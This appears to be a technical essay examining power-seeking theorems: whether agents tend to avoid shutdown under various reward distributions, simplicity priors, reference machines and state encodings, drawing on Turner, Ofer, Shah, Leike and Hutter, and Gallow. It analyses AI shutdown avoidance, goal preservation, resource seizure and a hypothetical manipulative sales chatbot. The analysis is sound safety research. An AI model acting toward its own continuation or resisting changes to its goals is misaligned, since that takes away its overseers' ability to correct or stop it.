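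Permuting a constant reward function leaves it unchanged, so its orbit has one member, under which continuing and shutdown are equally good. The orbit theorems still cover it, because they require only that at least as many members strictly favor continuing as strictly favor shutdown, and both counts are zero. But we can't infer from them what an agent with a constant reward would do. Turner's theorem for simplicity priors compares only reward functions that strictly favor one option, so it leaves constants out.

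When actions are tied, the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties. The reward-greedy agent that Turner and Tadepalli consider in Montezuma's Revenge breaks them uniformly at random. If the eight functions are equally likely and the agent in the off-switch environment picks at random between its two actions whenever they are tied, it continues with probability 5/8. If it picks at random among the best outcomes instead, the probability is 2/3, the same as under continuous IID rewards. If it always shuts down when the actions are tied, the probability is 3/8.

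Adding more fruits doesn't remove the ties. With ten fruits there are 2,048 functions, of which 1,023 strictly favour survival, one strictly favours shutdown and 1,024 are tied. The share that strictly favours survival stays below half however many fruits there are. If each reward is equally likely to take any of k values, exactly 1/k of the functions are tied, because "off" matches the best fruit one time in k, whatever that fruit is worth. Simple goals tend to use few values, so for them the treatment of ties can matter more than the number of options. With the four-program machine that lists "off" first, continuing has between 20% and 73% of the weight, depending on how much of the constant function's weight is counted toward it.

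### Zero reward and a busy planner

Agents with trivial rewards need not be passive. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies how to infer what people want from what they do. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. Many pairs fit any given policy, and the simplest is not necessarily the right one.

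But three degenerate pairs fit every policy:

- an indifferent planner that outputs π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

None of them can be much more complicated than the simplest pair that fits. Given that simplest pair, a program can apply its planner to its reward to get π, then build any of the three from π with a few more instructions. If these steps add at most c bits, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum. By a similar argument, negating both parts of any pair gives another pair that fits and has comparable complexity. Someone who competently pursues chocolate looks just like someone who hates it and always chooses the worst option by their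 own lights. (The result assumes a "reasonable" language in which c is small. There are languages that give the sensible pair a one-bit code and everything else a very long one.)

The proof doesn't show that a degenerate pair is simpler than the sensible one. The shortest description of the behaviour may be the sensible planner applied to the sensible reward, and the degenerate pairs would then take slightly longer to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is unlikely for humans, since a sensible pair must also specify how strong each bias is, for instance that irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They call this a conjecture. It seems plausible, but the main evidence is that nobody has found a simple way to separate people's values from their mistakes.

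In the off-switch environment, an agent that always continues and takes the cherry could have the reward function "1 at cherry" and an optimal planner. It could also have a reward of zero and a planner that always continues and takes the cherry. In the second case, the agent has the simplest possible reward function and still avoids shutdown every time. Its behaviour comes from the planner, which the power-seeking theorems don't address. Assuming that agents' reward functions are simple is therefore not enough, because a zero reward is compatible with any behaviour if the planner can be arbitrarily complicated.

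Requiring the planner to be a maximiser rules out the indifferent planner, but a pair similar to the greedy one remains. Every policy is strictly optimal for the reward function that gives a reward of 1 for following it, at any discount rate below 1, and this function takes only a few more bits to describe than the policy. For the very simple policy "always take the first action", this reward function is the fixed-action goal in the table. Once rewards can depend on actions, every simple policy is therefore optimal for some simple reward function, whether or not the policy leads to shutdown.

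### Shah's remark about explicit utility functions

Shah took nearly the opposite view of simple goals, and thought that simple utility functions were especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. A utility function, like a reward function, is a rule that scores what happens. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to each action the agent takes and 0 to every other, so calling an agent a utility maximiser implies very little about it. But Shah expected an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function must be relatively simple to be represented at all.

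This argument is convincing against very complicated functions, such as those that fit Ngo's randomly acting agents. With four actions and 1,000 states, a function that rewards one randomly chosen action in each state typically takes about 2,000 bits to specify. Requiring an explicit representation excludes most of the utility functions that merely record what an agent does.

The problem is with the simplest utility functions. Shah's examples of agents that are not goal-directed include one that always chooses the action beginning with the letter "A". A utility function for this agent fits on one line, and a constant function is even shorter. Shah wrote "most of the time" and offered an expectation, not a theorem, so a few exceptions don't refute the remark. But exceptions this short could have a large share of the weight.

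Even where the remark is right, a goal-directed agent need not avoid shutdown. An agent explicitly rewarded for being off might plan carefully and get round obstacles to be switched off.

### Would anyone keep such an agent?

Trivial goals largely don't matter, because few people would build an agent with one or keep it after seeing what it did. We can calculate how much this rules out.

In the earlier four-program machine, with the outcomes in the order "off", "cherry", "apple", the constant has a weight of 1/2 and "1 at cherry" has 1/8. If an owner wants cherries and discards any agent that fails to bring one, and an agent with tied outcomes picks among them at random each time, the first trial eliminates the goals "off" and "apple". An agent with the constant reward brings a cherry a third of the time, so the constant keeps a weight of 1/6 and still makes up 4/7 of the remaining weight.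 After five trials, its share is below 2%.

Each test that random behaviour passes half the time halves the constant's weight, as one extra bit of program would. If the shortest useful goal is 95 bits longer than the constant, 95 correct choices between two actions make up the difference. Any serious task involves far more choices than that, so requiring useful behaviour rules out agents that act at random for lack of a goal. It also rules out fixed-action goals as soon as the task needs a different action. A zero reward remains possible only if something else in the agent, such as a fixed rule for breaking ties, produces the useful behaviour, which is the case of the indifferent planner again.

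The cherry test also removes every goal that makes shutdown strictly best, but only because the agent can't fetch a cherry in this environment without continuing. To see what usefulness implies about shutdown itself, we need an environment in which the agent can do the job and then switch itself off. Suppose it can either shut down at once or deliver a cherry, and after delivering can either shut down or idle, in both cases for ever. Three short reward functions all make delivery strictly optimal at any γ strictly between 0 and 1:

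| Reward at delivery | Reward while idle | Reward at "off" | After delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Tied |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Stay on |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Shut down |

An owner who checks only for cherries will keep all three agents. Their goals differ by a number or two, and which has the shortest description depends on the machine. Requiring agents to be useful rules out most of the trivial goals but doesn't determine whether the remaining goals favour staying on. That depends on what else the owner observes and rewards, which is covered in the section on goals selected by training.

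## How the description of states and the choice of machine change the answer

Weighting reward functions by program length requires deciding what counts as a state and which machine runs the programs. Either decision can determine whether keeping options open tends to be optimal, even though neither changes anything in the world.

### A log that nobody reads

In 2021 Turner and a forum commenter, Ofer, argued at length about states. Ofer's example was a student who describes every action in a blog that no one reads. If the modeller counts the blog's contents as part of the state, one situation becomes several states whenever the student could have reached it by different actions. Paths that used to meet no longer do, so the environment turns into a regular tree, in which every state leads to the same number of new ones. With IID rewards, POWER is then equal everywhere. (This is exact for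 a log that never ends. With a finite log, POWER is equal among states whose logs have the same length.)

Suppose the agent in the off-switch environment has two actions, left and right. At the start, left shuts it down and right takes it to the stop-over state, where left leads to the cherry and right to the apple. In a terminal state, neither action does anything. If the state also includes a log of the first ten actions, there are 2^10 = 1,024 complete logs, and the agent is off in the 512 that begin with left. At γ = 1, with continuous IID rewards, continuing is then optimal with probability 1/2, instead of 2/3 without the log. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, "off" and the stop-over state both have a POWER of 512/513, the average of the largest of 512 draws.

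This only happens if the log keeps running after shutdown. If the log stops when the agent shuts down, there are one "off" state and 512 states with a fruit, and continuing is optimal with probability 512/513, or about 99.8%.

Ofer argued that an environment can contain such a log without anyone adding it, as long as the agent's past actions can be worked out from the current state. This is true of any deterministic environment whose dynamics can be run backwards, unless two actions have exactly the same effect, and Ofer thought it plausible for very complex environments in general. One example is a security camera filming a robot. Turner objected that a camera records nothing more once the robot is destroyed, while Ofer's log "supernaturally" goes on recording. Ofer replied by imagining the robot shut in a box, where its movements still leave traces but affect nothing outside. That works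 for a confined agent, but it seems less apt for one that is off, because it makes no choices to record.

They had the same disagreement about a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the window. Ofer thought that a capable enough chatbot might still manipulate the customer and seize resources to secure its payments. Turner answered that this describes one reward function, whereas a tendency has to hold for most of them. In this model, the agent has no power to gain or lose, because nothing that happens in the world can change its ability to write text.

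### The agent's own encoding

Ofer's examples suggest that the theorems depend on arbitrary modelling choices. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner replies that the modeller isn't free to choose. A trained policy maps observations to actions, so the states are fixed by how the builders encode observations and actions, together with the dynamics of the task. Turner accepts that optimal policies would tend to die immediately if running into Pac-Man's red ghost led to 5 googolplex different "game over" states, but points out that the existence of so many states is a testable claim about the encoding, and that the claim is false.

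Another commenter objected that this just moves the subjective choice to the agent's architecture. Turner replied that one can have beliefs about which architectures people will build and which reward functions are likely for each. Given those beliefs and the dynamics, he said, there is nothing else to choose.

This settles which count applies to a given agent, and it answers part of the worry about Thorstad's Dreamland, since an agent that can't tell the dream states apart has only one dream state. But suppose two robots have the same body and job, and one also receives a running transcript of its past commands as input. If the transcript continues after shutdown, the orbit theorem favours avoiding shutdown for the first robot and is neutral for the second. It is hard to believe that a transcript would make a robot indifferent to shutdown. The counts are correct for both robots. The problem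 comes from weighting all goals equally, which gives nearly all the weight in the second case to goals that depend on the transcript's contents.

### Would simple goals ignore the log?

Ofer drew roughly this conclusion and proposed weighting reward functions by how likely we are to meet an agent that pursues them, which should probably involve a simplicity prior. An agent with two available actions can produce 2^n different logs of n actions. An arbitrary table that assigns 0 or 1 to each log therefore takes about 2^n bits to describe, or 1,024 bits for n = 10. Very few goals that depend on the log have short descriptions, so a simplicity prior should work much like a rule that goals ignore the log, and the tendency to avoid shutdown should return.

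Turner agreed that such a rule would bring the tendency back. An IID distribution over the original five states, carried over to the logged environment, contains only reward functions that ignore the log, and continuing is still optimal with probability 2/3. But Turner considered this a heavy assumption about goals, and held that the tendency vanishes for most goals over states that include the log. Turner also did not find it obvious that a simplicity prior would have the effect Ofer wanted, because some goals that use the log are very easy to write. For example, the reward function "1 if the log begins with these actions, 0 otherwise" makes any chosen sequence of actions optimal.

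Ofer replied that constant reward functions are easy to write too, and that a few easy exceptions don't show what most simple goals lead to. Turner argued that a log makes such exceptions much more varied. Without a log, it is hard to find a reward function for Pac-Man, with γ close to 1, that makes it optimal to begin by circling the level counterclockwise, but a log makes every opening equally easy to reward. The exchange ended without agreement, although Turner expected real agents to avoid shutdown, because the goals people want to give them are highly structured.

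Both claims about length are right, and a toy calculation shows how they combine. Suppose the first bit of each program determines whether the goal ignores the log, so that half the weight goes to each kind. Suppose also that the goals using the log reward "left" and "right" openings equally often. If continuing has 2/3 of the weight among the goals that ignore the log, it has

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12

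of the total, or about 58%. The log has weakened the tendency without removing it. But if the goals that ignore the log favour shutdown by two to one, as they did on the toy machine in the first section, continuing gets only 5/12. Ofer's remedy restores whatever tendency simple goals had before anyone added a log, and it can't make that tendency favour survival.

The program that copies random bits gives patternless tables a fixed share of the weight, so it is also not enough for most goals using the log to be long. The machine determines the size of that share and how many bits it takes to mention the log.

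### Flipping pixels

A later post by Turner, under which Shah made and retracted the claim about simplicity priors, gives figures for the effect of different kinds of goal. In the post's example, an agent sees a square black-and-white image and chooses one pixel to flip at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first step, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on what it sees. If it starts with the second pixel, it stays in control.

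With an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each step offers 10,000 choices. After dying, the agent can see only one sequence of images. After surviving the first step, it can produce 10,000^49 = 10^196 different sequences. Suppose its goal gives a score to each complete sequence of observations. For each surviving sequence, there is a permutation that swaps it with the death sequence, so by the n-fold count of the retargetability theorem, at least

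10^196 / (10^196 + 1)

of every orbit favours survival or is indifferent. For almost all goals, one can leave out "or is indifferent".

A version with 2 by 2 pixels shows how much this depends on what the goal scores. The dynamics are the same in each row.

| What the goal scores | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving the first step | Share of each orbit that favours survival, ignoring ties |
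|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of observations | 1 | 4^49, about 3 × 10^29 | All but about 1 in 3 × 10^29 |
| States, with average reward | 1 | 16 | At least 16/17 |
| Sequences of actions and observations | 4^49 | 4^49 | 1/2 |

The second row is much weaker than the first because a goal that averages rewards over states depends only on where the agent ends up, and there are far fewer final images than sequences of images. In the third row, the agent can keep choosing actions after death and the goal can score each choice differently, so neither action is favoured, as with the action log.

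(Turner's figure of 16/17 seems slightly too high for the rules as given. The agent flips exactly one pixel per step, so after 50 steps an even number of pixels differ from the starting image, and only 8 of the 16 images are possible. The guaranteed share is then 8/9. If the agent may also leave the image alone, all 16 are possible and 16/17 is right.)

Turner illustrated the first result by saying that two atoms picked at random from the universe are about 10^117 times more likely to be the same atom than a goal is to favour dying. Shah remarked that this makes sense only if goals are uniformly distributed. Under a simplicity prior, the objection to Shah's retracted claim applies here too, because singling out one of 10^196 sequences takes about 651 bits, which cancels the advantage of having so many. Some surviving sequences are much easier to describe, such as the one in which the agent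 flips the second pixel at every step. Either these or the death sequence could hold most of the weight.

### A machine for any answer

Even with the states fixed, the weights depend on the reference machine. A constant of 100 bits in the invariance theorem hardly matters for a string whose shortest description has a million bits. But in the off-switch environment, the description lengths of the goals of interest may differ by only two or three bits, so a much smaller constant can reverse their order.

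Müller's 2010 paper *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. Let s be the result of a million fair coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine almost certainly gives s a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine outputs s when it reads the program 0. When a program begins with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, because it can do everything the first can with programs one bit longer, but it gives s a weight of more than 1/2.

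One can push this further and give a chosen reward function R* nearly all the weight. Let the new machine count the 1s at the start of its program. If it meets a 0 before it has counted k of them, it stops and outputs R*. If it reaches k, it runs the ordinary machine on whatever follows. R* then has a weight of at least

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2^(−k) = 1 − 2^(−k).

With k = 10, R* has at least 99.9% of the weight. The agent therefore shuts down with a probability of at least 99.9% if R* gives 1 at "off" and 0 elsewhere, and continues with at least that probability if R* gives 1 at "cherry" instead. Reordering the outcomes on the four-program machine had a similar but weaker effect. The machine could also respond to its early 0s by filling the reward table with random numbers from a fine grid. Continuing would then be optimal with a probability of about 2/3, as under IID rewards. So some simplicity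 priors reproduce the original theorem almost exactly, and others reverse it.

The choice of machine matters little for prediction. Someone who uses a simplicity prior to predict a computable sequence makes a limited number of mistakes, and changing the machine raises that limit by at most a constant, because enough data will outweigh a poor initial prior. But when the prior describes which goal an agent has, the goal is drawn once, and later observations don't make it depend any less on the prior's weights.

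### Bad priors for an ideal agent

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that the choice of machine can matter just as much in a related problem. They studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that is given its reward but doesn't know its environment. The power-seeking theorems assume the reverse. AIXI weights every computable environment by a simplicity prior and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

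Their first example is the "indifference prior", for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. With two possible actions per step, the rigged machine first reads m random bits. At each step whose bit is 1, it swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the simulated environment. The environment therefore receives random actions no matter what the agent does. The choice of machine alone makes every policy optimal, as a constant reward function would.

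The "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy π. Leike and Hutter add an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows π, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. The proof goes roughly as follows, with rewards scaled so that every policy has a value between 0 and 1.

1. Choose a small number ε, and give the threatening environment 1/ε times the weight of the ordinary mixture. With ε = 0.01, it has about 99% of the total.
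2. As long as the agent follows π, both make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights.
3. Deviating is worth nothing in the threatening environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099.
4. If the agent expects more than 0.01 from following π, it never deviates.

Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI sticks to π and earns 1/3 per step on average, while coin-toss guesses would earn 1/2. If AIXI cared only about the next step, the threat wouldn't keep it on π. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, from acting at all.

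Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory because it depends on the choice of machine. The usual measure of intelligence for such agents also depends on the machine, because it averages an agent's rewards over environments weighted by the same kind of prior. For any chosen margin, there is a machine for which an agent that does nothing scores within that margin of the highest possible score.

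Leike and Hutter's main technical tool carries over directly to goals. Mixing a simplicity prior over environments, in any positive rational proportion, with any environment of the same broadly computable kind gives another universal mixture. The machine that counts 1s does the same for reward functions. Leike and Hutter suggest making the agent explore more, but this remedy doesn't carry over. Exploration helps by testing the agent's beliefs about its environment, and such tests can't show that the agent should have had a different goal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives Thompson sampling as an example of exploration, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one.

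### Müller's search for a natural machine

Most people would call Müller's second machine unnatural, and Müller tried to express this judgement mathematically. The unnatural machine can easily imitate the ordinary one, by putting a 1 in front of each program. The ordinary machine can imitate the unnatural one only by using a program that contains all million bits of s. So perhaps unnatural machines are the ones that are hard for other machines to imitate.

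To test this idea, Müller considered a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads one random bit. It then behaves like some machine, perhaps a different one, on the rest of its input, and if that machine is universal, the walk moves to it. (If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that bit.) If the walk eventually visited each machine a fixed fraction of the time, these fractions would be natural weights for the machines. Averaging over the machines with these weights would give every string, and so every reward function, a weight that depends on no particular machine.

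The walk doesn't settle down. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines, in which the i-th leads to the next one with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The probability of following the chain for ever is at least

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 0.289,

so the walk can wander off and never return. One might hope to avoid this chain by choosing a better walk, but Müller has a second argument that makes this look unlikely. Take any computable way of renaming strings and apply it to the output of every machine. Which machines imitate which stays exactly the same, so a string and its renamed version must have the same natural weight. Since one can rename a string to infinitely many others, they would all need equal weights. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and if the weights were zero no string would have any.

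Müller also found restricted sets of machines for which the walk does settle down, such as sets in which a certain string of input bits always resets the machine. But renaming the outputs throughout such a set produces another set that is just as natural. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail because there are always several ways to code objects as strings. This is a persuasive interpretation, but not a theorem about every possible attempt.

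Renaming states resembles applying the permutations in the orbit theorems, and a small environment has only finitely many states to rename. One could therefore average a simplicity prior over all 120 permutations of the five states in the off-switch environment. The averaged prior treats "off", "cherry" and "apple" alike, so its orbit has one member, and continuing is at least as likely to be strictly optimal as shutting down. This may seem to be a way of getting probabilities from the orbit theorems.

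The difficulty is that "off" is the only terminal state that the agent can reach in one step. A change of notation renames the states in both the rewards and the description of the environment, so "1 at the nearest terminal state" remains a reward for being off. Such renaming gives a reason to treat "cherry" and "apple" alike, since their positions match, but no reason to treat "off" like either of them. The average over 120 permutations renames the states only in the rewards, so it assumes the symmetry between "off" and the fruits that it was meant to justify.

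Another response is to put a prior on the machines themselves. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) does this, but finds that if the prior covers all universal machines, the resulting priors belong to the same class as ordinary simplicity priors. Someone still has to choose the weights for the machines, and that choice amounts to choosing a machine. The paper presents this as a partial answer to the search for natural machines, since any special class with better properties would have to restrict the weights given to machines.

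### Three ways to limit the choice

The most obvious limit is to allow only machines that can simulate some agreed ordinary machine with a short program, and that the ordinary machine can simulate with a short program. This excludes Müller's machine with its million random bits. Leike and Hutter object that it only moves the choice to the ordinary machine. A second problem is that biasing a machine towards something simple takes few bits. With ε = 0.01, the machine for the dogmatic prior needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. In the other direction, the simulating program consists mainly of a description of the policy, ε and the ordinary machine itself. The machine that favours "1 at off" with k = 10 needs ten extra bits in one direction, and in the other only a description of a very simple goal and a rule for counting 1s.

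If each machine can simulate the other with a program of at most c bits, switching machines changes every weight by a factor of at most 2^c. The weight of the goals that favour survival may fall by this factor while the weight of those that favour shutdown rises by it, so the odds can change by a factor of up to 2^(2c), or 1,024 when c = 5. To guarantee that a two-to-one majority doesn't become a minority, c would have to be at most half a bit.

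*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. They could still write in their favourite languages and count the interpreters as background knowledge. This would make the constants in theorems small and open to inspection, which is useful. But agreement among theorists gives no reason to think that agents' goals follow the agreed machine's weights. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that the attempt to get a universal method of prediction from computability fails, and describes a common view among Bayesians that a prior expresses assumptions which nobody can justify absolutely. The choice of machine is an assumption of this kind when the prior is over goals.

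A better-motivated choice is the agent's own model of the world. If an agent stores its goal as a formula, the formula has to use the agent's concepts, so the relevant length is the length in those concepts. This extends Turner's argument about encodings from states to languages, and it replaces an arbitrary choice with a question about a particular agent. It also gives the dispute over the log a definite answer for that agent. Ofer conceded that how easy it is to reward a given sequence of actions depends on how easily one can compute past actions from the state. An agent whose model already lists its past actions can express such a goal in a few symbols, while one that would have to reconstruct them from the positions of atoms can't.

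The drawback is that no general result follows, because one agent may have a single symbol for being off while another may need a long description of its own hardware. Someone would have to examine the agent to find out, and its model may not be cleanly separable from its goals. Some concepts could have short descriptions because the agent's goal uses them, and then those lengths would be poor evidence about which goal it was likely to have.

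The third possibility is to assert only what holds for every universal machine. Müller's later theory of what observers should expect to experience next takes this approach, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains. The theory fixes a machine, but counts a statement as a prediction only if it doesn't depend on which machine was chosen. Such statements mostly concern observers whose states contain a lot of information, for whom a constant number of bits matters little.

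For the off switch, this standard establishes only that the probabilities of shutdown and survival are both above zero. Some machines give more than 99.9% of the weight to shutdown and others give as much to survival, and a larger k brings either figure as close to 100% as one likes. Turner's theorem for simplicity priors is also true for every machine, but only because its O(1) term can be as large as the machine requires. Larger environments don't help in the way that longer strings help with prediction, because the description "1 at off, 0 elsewhere" stays short however many fruits there are.

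## Rewards that are smooth, correlated or built from features

Few real goals give every state its own unrelated reward. A reward function that assigns 5 to a cherry probably assigns about 5 to a slightly riper one, and most reward functions people write depend on a few features, such as points or distance. One can build these facts into a distribution over goals without choosing a reference machine, but must decide which states are alike.

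### Two similar fruits

Suppose that in the off-switch environment at γ = 1, the rewards at "off", "cherry" and "apple" each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward at "off" is independent of the other two, which have correlation ρ with each other.

Shutdown is best when R(off) − R(cherry) and R(off) − R(apple) are both positive. Each difference has variance 2. Their covariance is 1 + ρ, because they share R(off) and the fruits contribute ρ, so their correlation is (1 + ρ)/2. Two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation r are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). Hence

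P(off is best) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2)/(2π).

| ρ | Shutdown is best | Continuing is best |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At ρ = 0 this is the IID result, and at ρ = 1 the two fruits always have the same reward, so they count as one option. Correlation also reduces the effect of having many similar options. With a hundred fruits and a correlation of 0.9 between each pair, shutdown is best about 28% of the time, compared with 1% under IID rewards. The hundred fruits then count as about two and a half independent ones. At a correlation of 0.99, they count as about one and a third.

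No level of correlation can make shutdown best more than half the time here, because "off" must at least beat "cherry" to be best, and it does that only half the time. The toy machines in earlier sections could make shutdown likelier than survival because they gave "off" a better chance than either fruit alone.

If all three outcomes have the same correlation with one another, the probability that shutdown is best stays at 1/3 for every ρ below 1. Each reward then behaves like the sum of a shared part and an independent part, and the shared part shifts all three rewards equally without affecting their order. Smoothness therefore weakens the case for continuing only if the fruits resemble each other more than they resemble "off". If "off" and "cherry" are the similar pair, with ρ = 0.9, shutdown is best only 27.5% of the time.

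This helps with Thorstad's Dreamland, which attracts most agents only if every dream state counts separately. With two independent fruits and a hundred dream states whose rewards are correlated at 0.99, the agent enters Dreamland about 41% of the time, compared with 98% if all the rewards were independent. It still prefers one of the two fruits to a single "off" state two times in three. One can therefore discount the dream states while still counting the fruits separately. But this requires a reason to think that goals distinguish between fruits more than between dreams, and the layout of the environment doesn't provide one.

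### Permuting weights instead of states

Turner discussed feature-based goals in a post about realistic objectives for agents. For example, Pac-Man earns points for eating dots, and a football program earns them for touchdowns. Most permutations of such a reward function assign high and low rewards to states without following any rule, so nobody could write them in terms of dots or touchdowns.

Suppose ten of an environment's 1,000 states are red, and the designer can set only one reward for red states and another for the rest. The reward function "1 for red, 0 for the rest" has an orbit of about 2.6 × 10^23 members, and the designer can express only one of them. The orbit theorems remain true, but they mostly count reward functions that this designer could never choose.

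Turner's alternative is to permute the weights of the features. If a state's reward is a weighted sum

R(s) = α₁f₁(s) + α₂f₂(s) + …,

swapping α₁ and α₂ always gives another reward function of the same form. (The item values in Montezuma's Revenge were weights of this kind.) In Turner's small example, the agent can settle in two states on the left or three on the right. One state on the left contains a triangle, two on the right contain a circle and a star, and the others are empty. Permuting states guarantees only that going right is optimal for half of each orbit. If the reward depends only on shape, permuting the three weights guarantees two thirds.

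That figure includes ties, which occur when all three weights are negative, because the agent then prefers an empty state and can reach one on either side. With independent standard normal weights, right is strictly better with probability 7/12, left is strictly better with probability 7/24, and the two tie with probability 1/8.

The move from states to weights works when the features fit the symmetry of the environment, meaning that swapping two states and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping their names. Features can also remove most of the power-seeking tendency. Turner notes that if the only features are "dead" and "alive", a ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favor of surviving can fall to 1 to 1. This is the ρ = 1 case again, because a thousand ways of being alive count as one.

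Even a symmetrical map may not be enough. In another of Turner's examples, the reward is α₁x + α₂y, where x and y are the agent's coordinates. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). The agent can stop at either point, so right is better exactly when 2α₁ + α₂ > 0. If both weights are −1, the agent goes left. Swapping the weights changes nothing because they are equal, so the orbit's only member favours left. Reversing their signs would make the agent go right, but that is not a permutation.

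What the agent learns in Turner's larger examples also depends on the signs of the reward weights. Suppose an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II is trained on a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If all the weights are zero, the agent learns nothing and soon loses. If all are negative, it learns to throw its resources away and has no further incentive to avoid losing. If any weight is positive, it learns to gather that resource, which requires staying in the game. The results are much the same in Minecraft, with rewards for iron ore and coal stored in chests after two in-game days, if the learning algorithm is good enough.

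A commenter objected that an agent wanting few resources might still attack if it started with a large stock or its opponent could interfere. Turner agreed that this could happen in other games, but had assumed the standard game and an opponent with a fixed strategy.

These conclusions seem right for the games as described, but permutation provides almost none of the support for them. If the signs of Minecraft's two weights were independent coin flips, both would be negative a quarter of the time. We expect the agent to gather ore because people who reward ore usually want more of it. Turner admits that one could have reached these results without the theory.

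What survives in general is the count for retargetable agents, with its condition that permuted goals must also be allowed ones. Turner expects people's ways of specifying objectives to be flexible enough for this in the cases that matter. That may be so for long lists of weights, but it is less likely for a reward with one or two features, where there is little to permute. (Turner has since added a warning that the post wrongly treats reward functions as the goals of trained agents.)

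### Randomly sampled desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow goes further than IID rewards on states and makes the agent's desires independent across whole histories of the world. Gallow uses this setup to test Bostrom's claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Gallow reasons that if intelligence is compatible with any desires, we should treat a superintelligent agent's desires as a random sample from all possible ones, unless someone has designed them carefully.

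"Random" here means that the agent's values for different histories are independent, and that each value has a continuous distribution, symmetric around a mean that is the same for every history. A history includes the agent's choices, so different acts never lead to the same history.

For any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent variables, each symmetric around the same mean, so it is symmetric around zero. With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to have the highest expected utility, and Gallow finds three biases.

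The agent tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. If the value of each history has the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an act's expected utility has standard deviation

σ × √(sum of the squared probabilities of its possible histories).

The expected utility of an act with one certain result has the full spread σ. An act with many possible results averages over them, so its expected utility is less likely to be extreme and the act is less likely to be best. In the off-switch case, suppose shutdown is certain and each fruit plan leads to one of two histories with equal probability. The correlation in the arcsine formula is then 2/3, and shutdown is best with probability 37% instead of 33%. In Gallow's own example, three acts have chances of 38%, 33% and 29% of being best.

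Gallow proves that when there are n acts, each has a chance of at least 1/2^(n−1). This minimum is 25% for three acts, so the bias can't be very strong. For ten acts it is only 1/512, so the bias could be much stronger.

Another bias favours keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose prize a or b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. Keeping them lets it choose the better of two histories, while changing them leads to only one. If the values of all three histories have the same continuous distribution, the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3, for the same reason that it continues in the off-switch environment. Correlation between these values strengthens the bias. If the agent cares mainly about the prize, getting a with old desires is worth nearly the same as getting a with new ones, and the probability rises towards 3/4.

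Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. In Gallow's calculation, the agent judges a change to its desires by the desires it has beforehand, so the calculation doesn't settle that dispute.

The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If an agent can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, and its desires for all ten have the same distribution, it waits with probability 9/10. Gallow stresses that this is not a bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice once more. With normally distributed desires, it plays in the first round about 64% of the time, because two of its three possible plans start with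 playing.

Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's fear that superintelligence would by default lead to catastrophe. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. Gallow's warning against confusing "more likely" with "likely" is fair, although in the example with ten prizes, one first choice has a 90% probability.

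### Objections to independence

When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* in 2023, readers objected to the independence assumption. They argued that histories that share most of their features should have similar values. One suggested a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which nearby points have correlated values. Gallow replied to a related criticism by asking for a better distribution. Gallow had chosen what seemed the most natural one available, as a charitable reading of the claim that desires could be anything.

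Another commenter argued that most agents with random desires would begin by improving their technology or gathering resources, to have more control over the world later. Gallow answered that two biases compete, because more plans may begin with gaining power but those plans may also leave more to chance. Gallow had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

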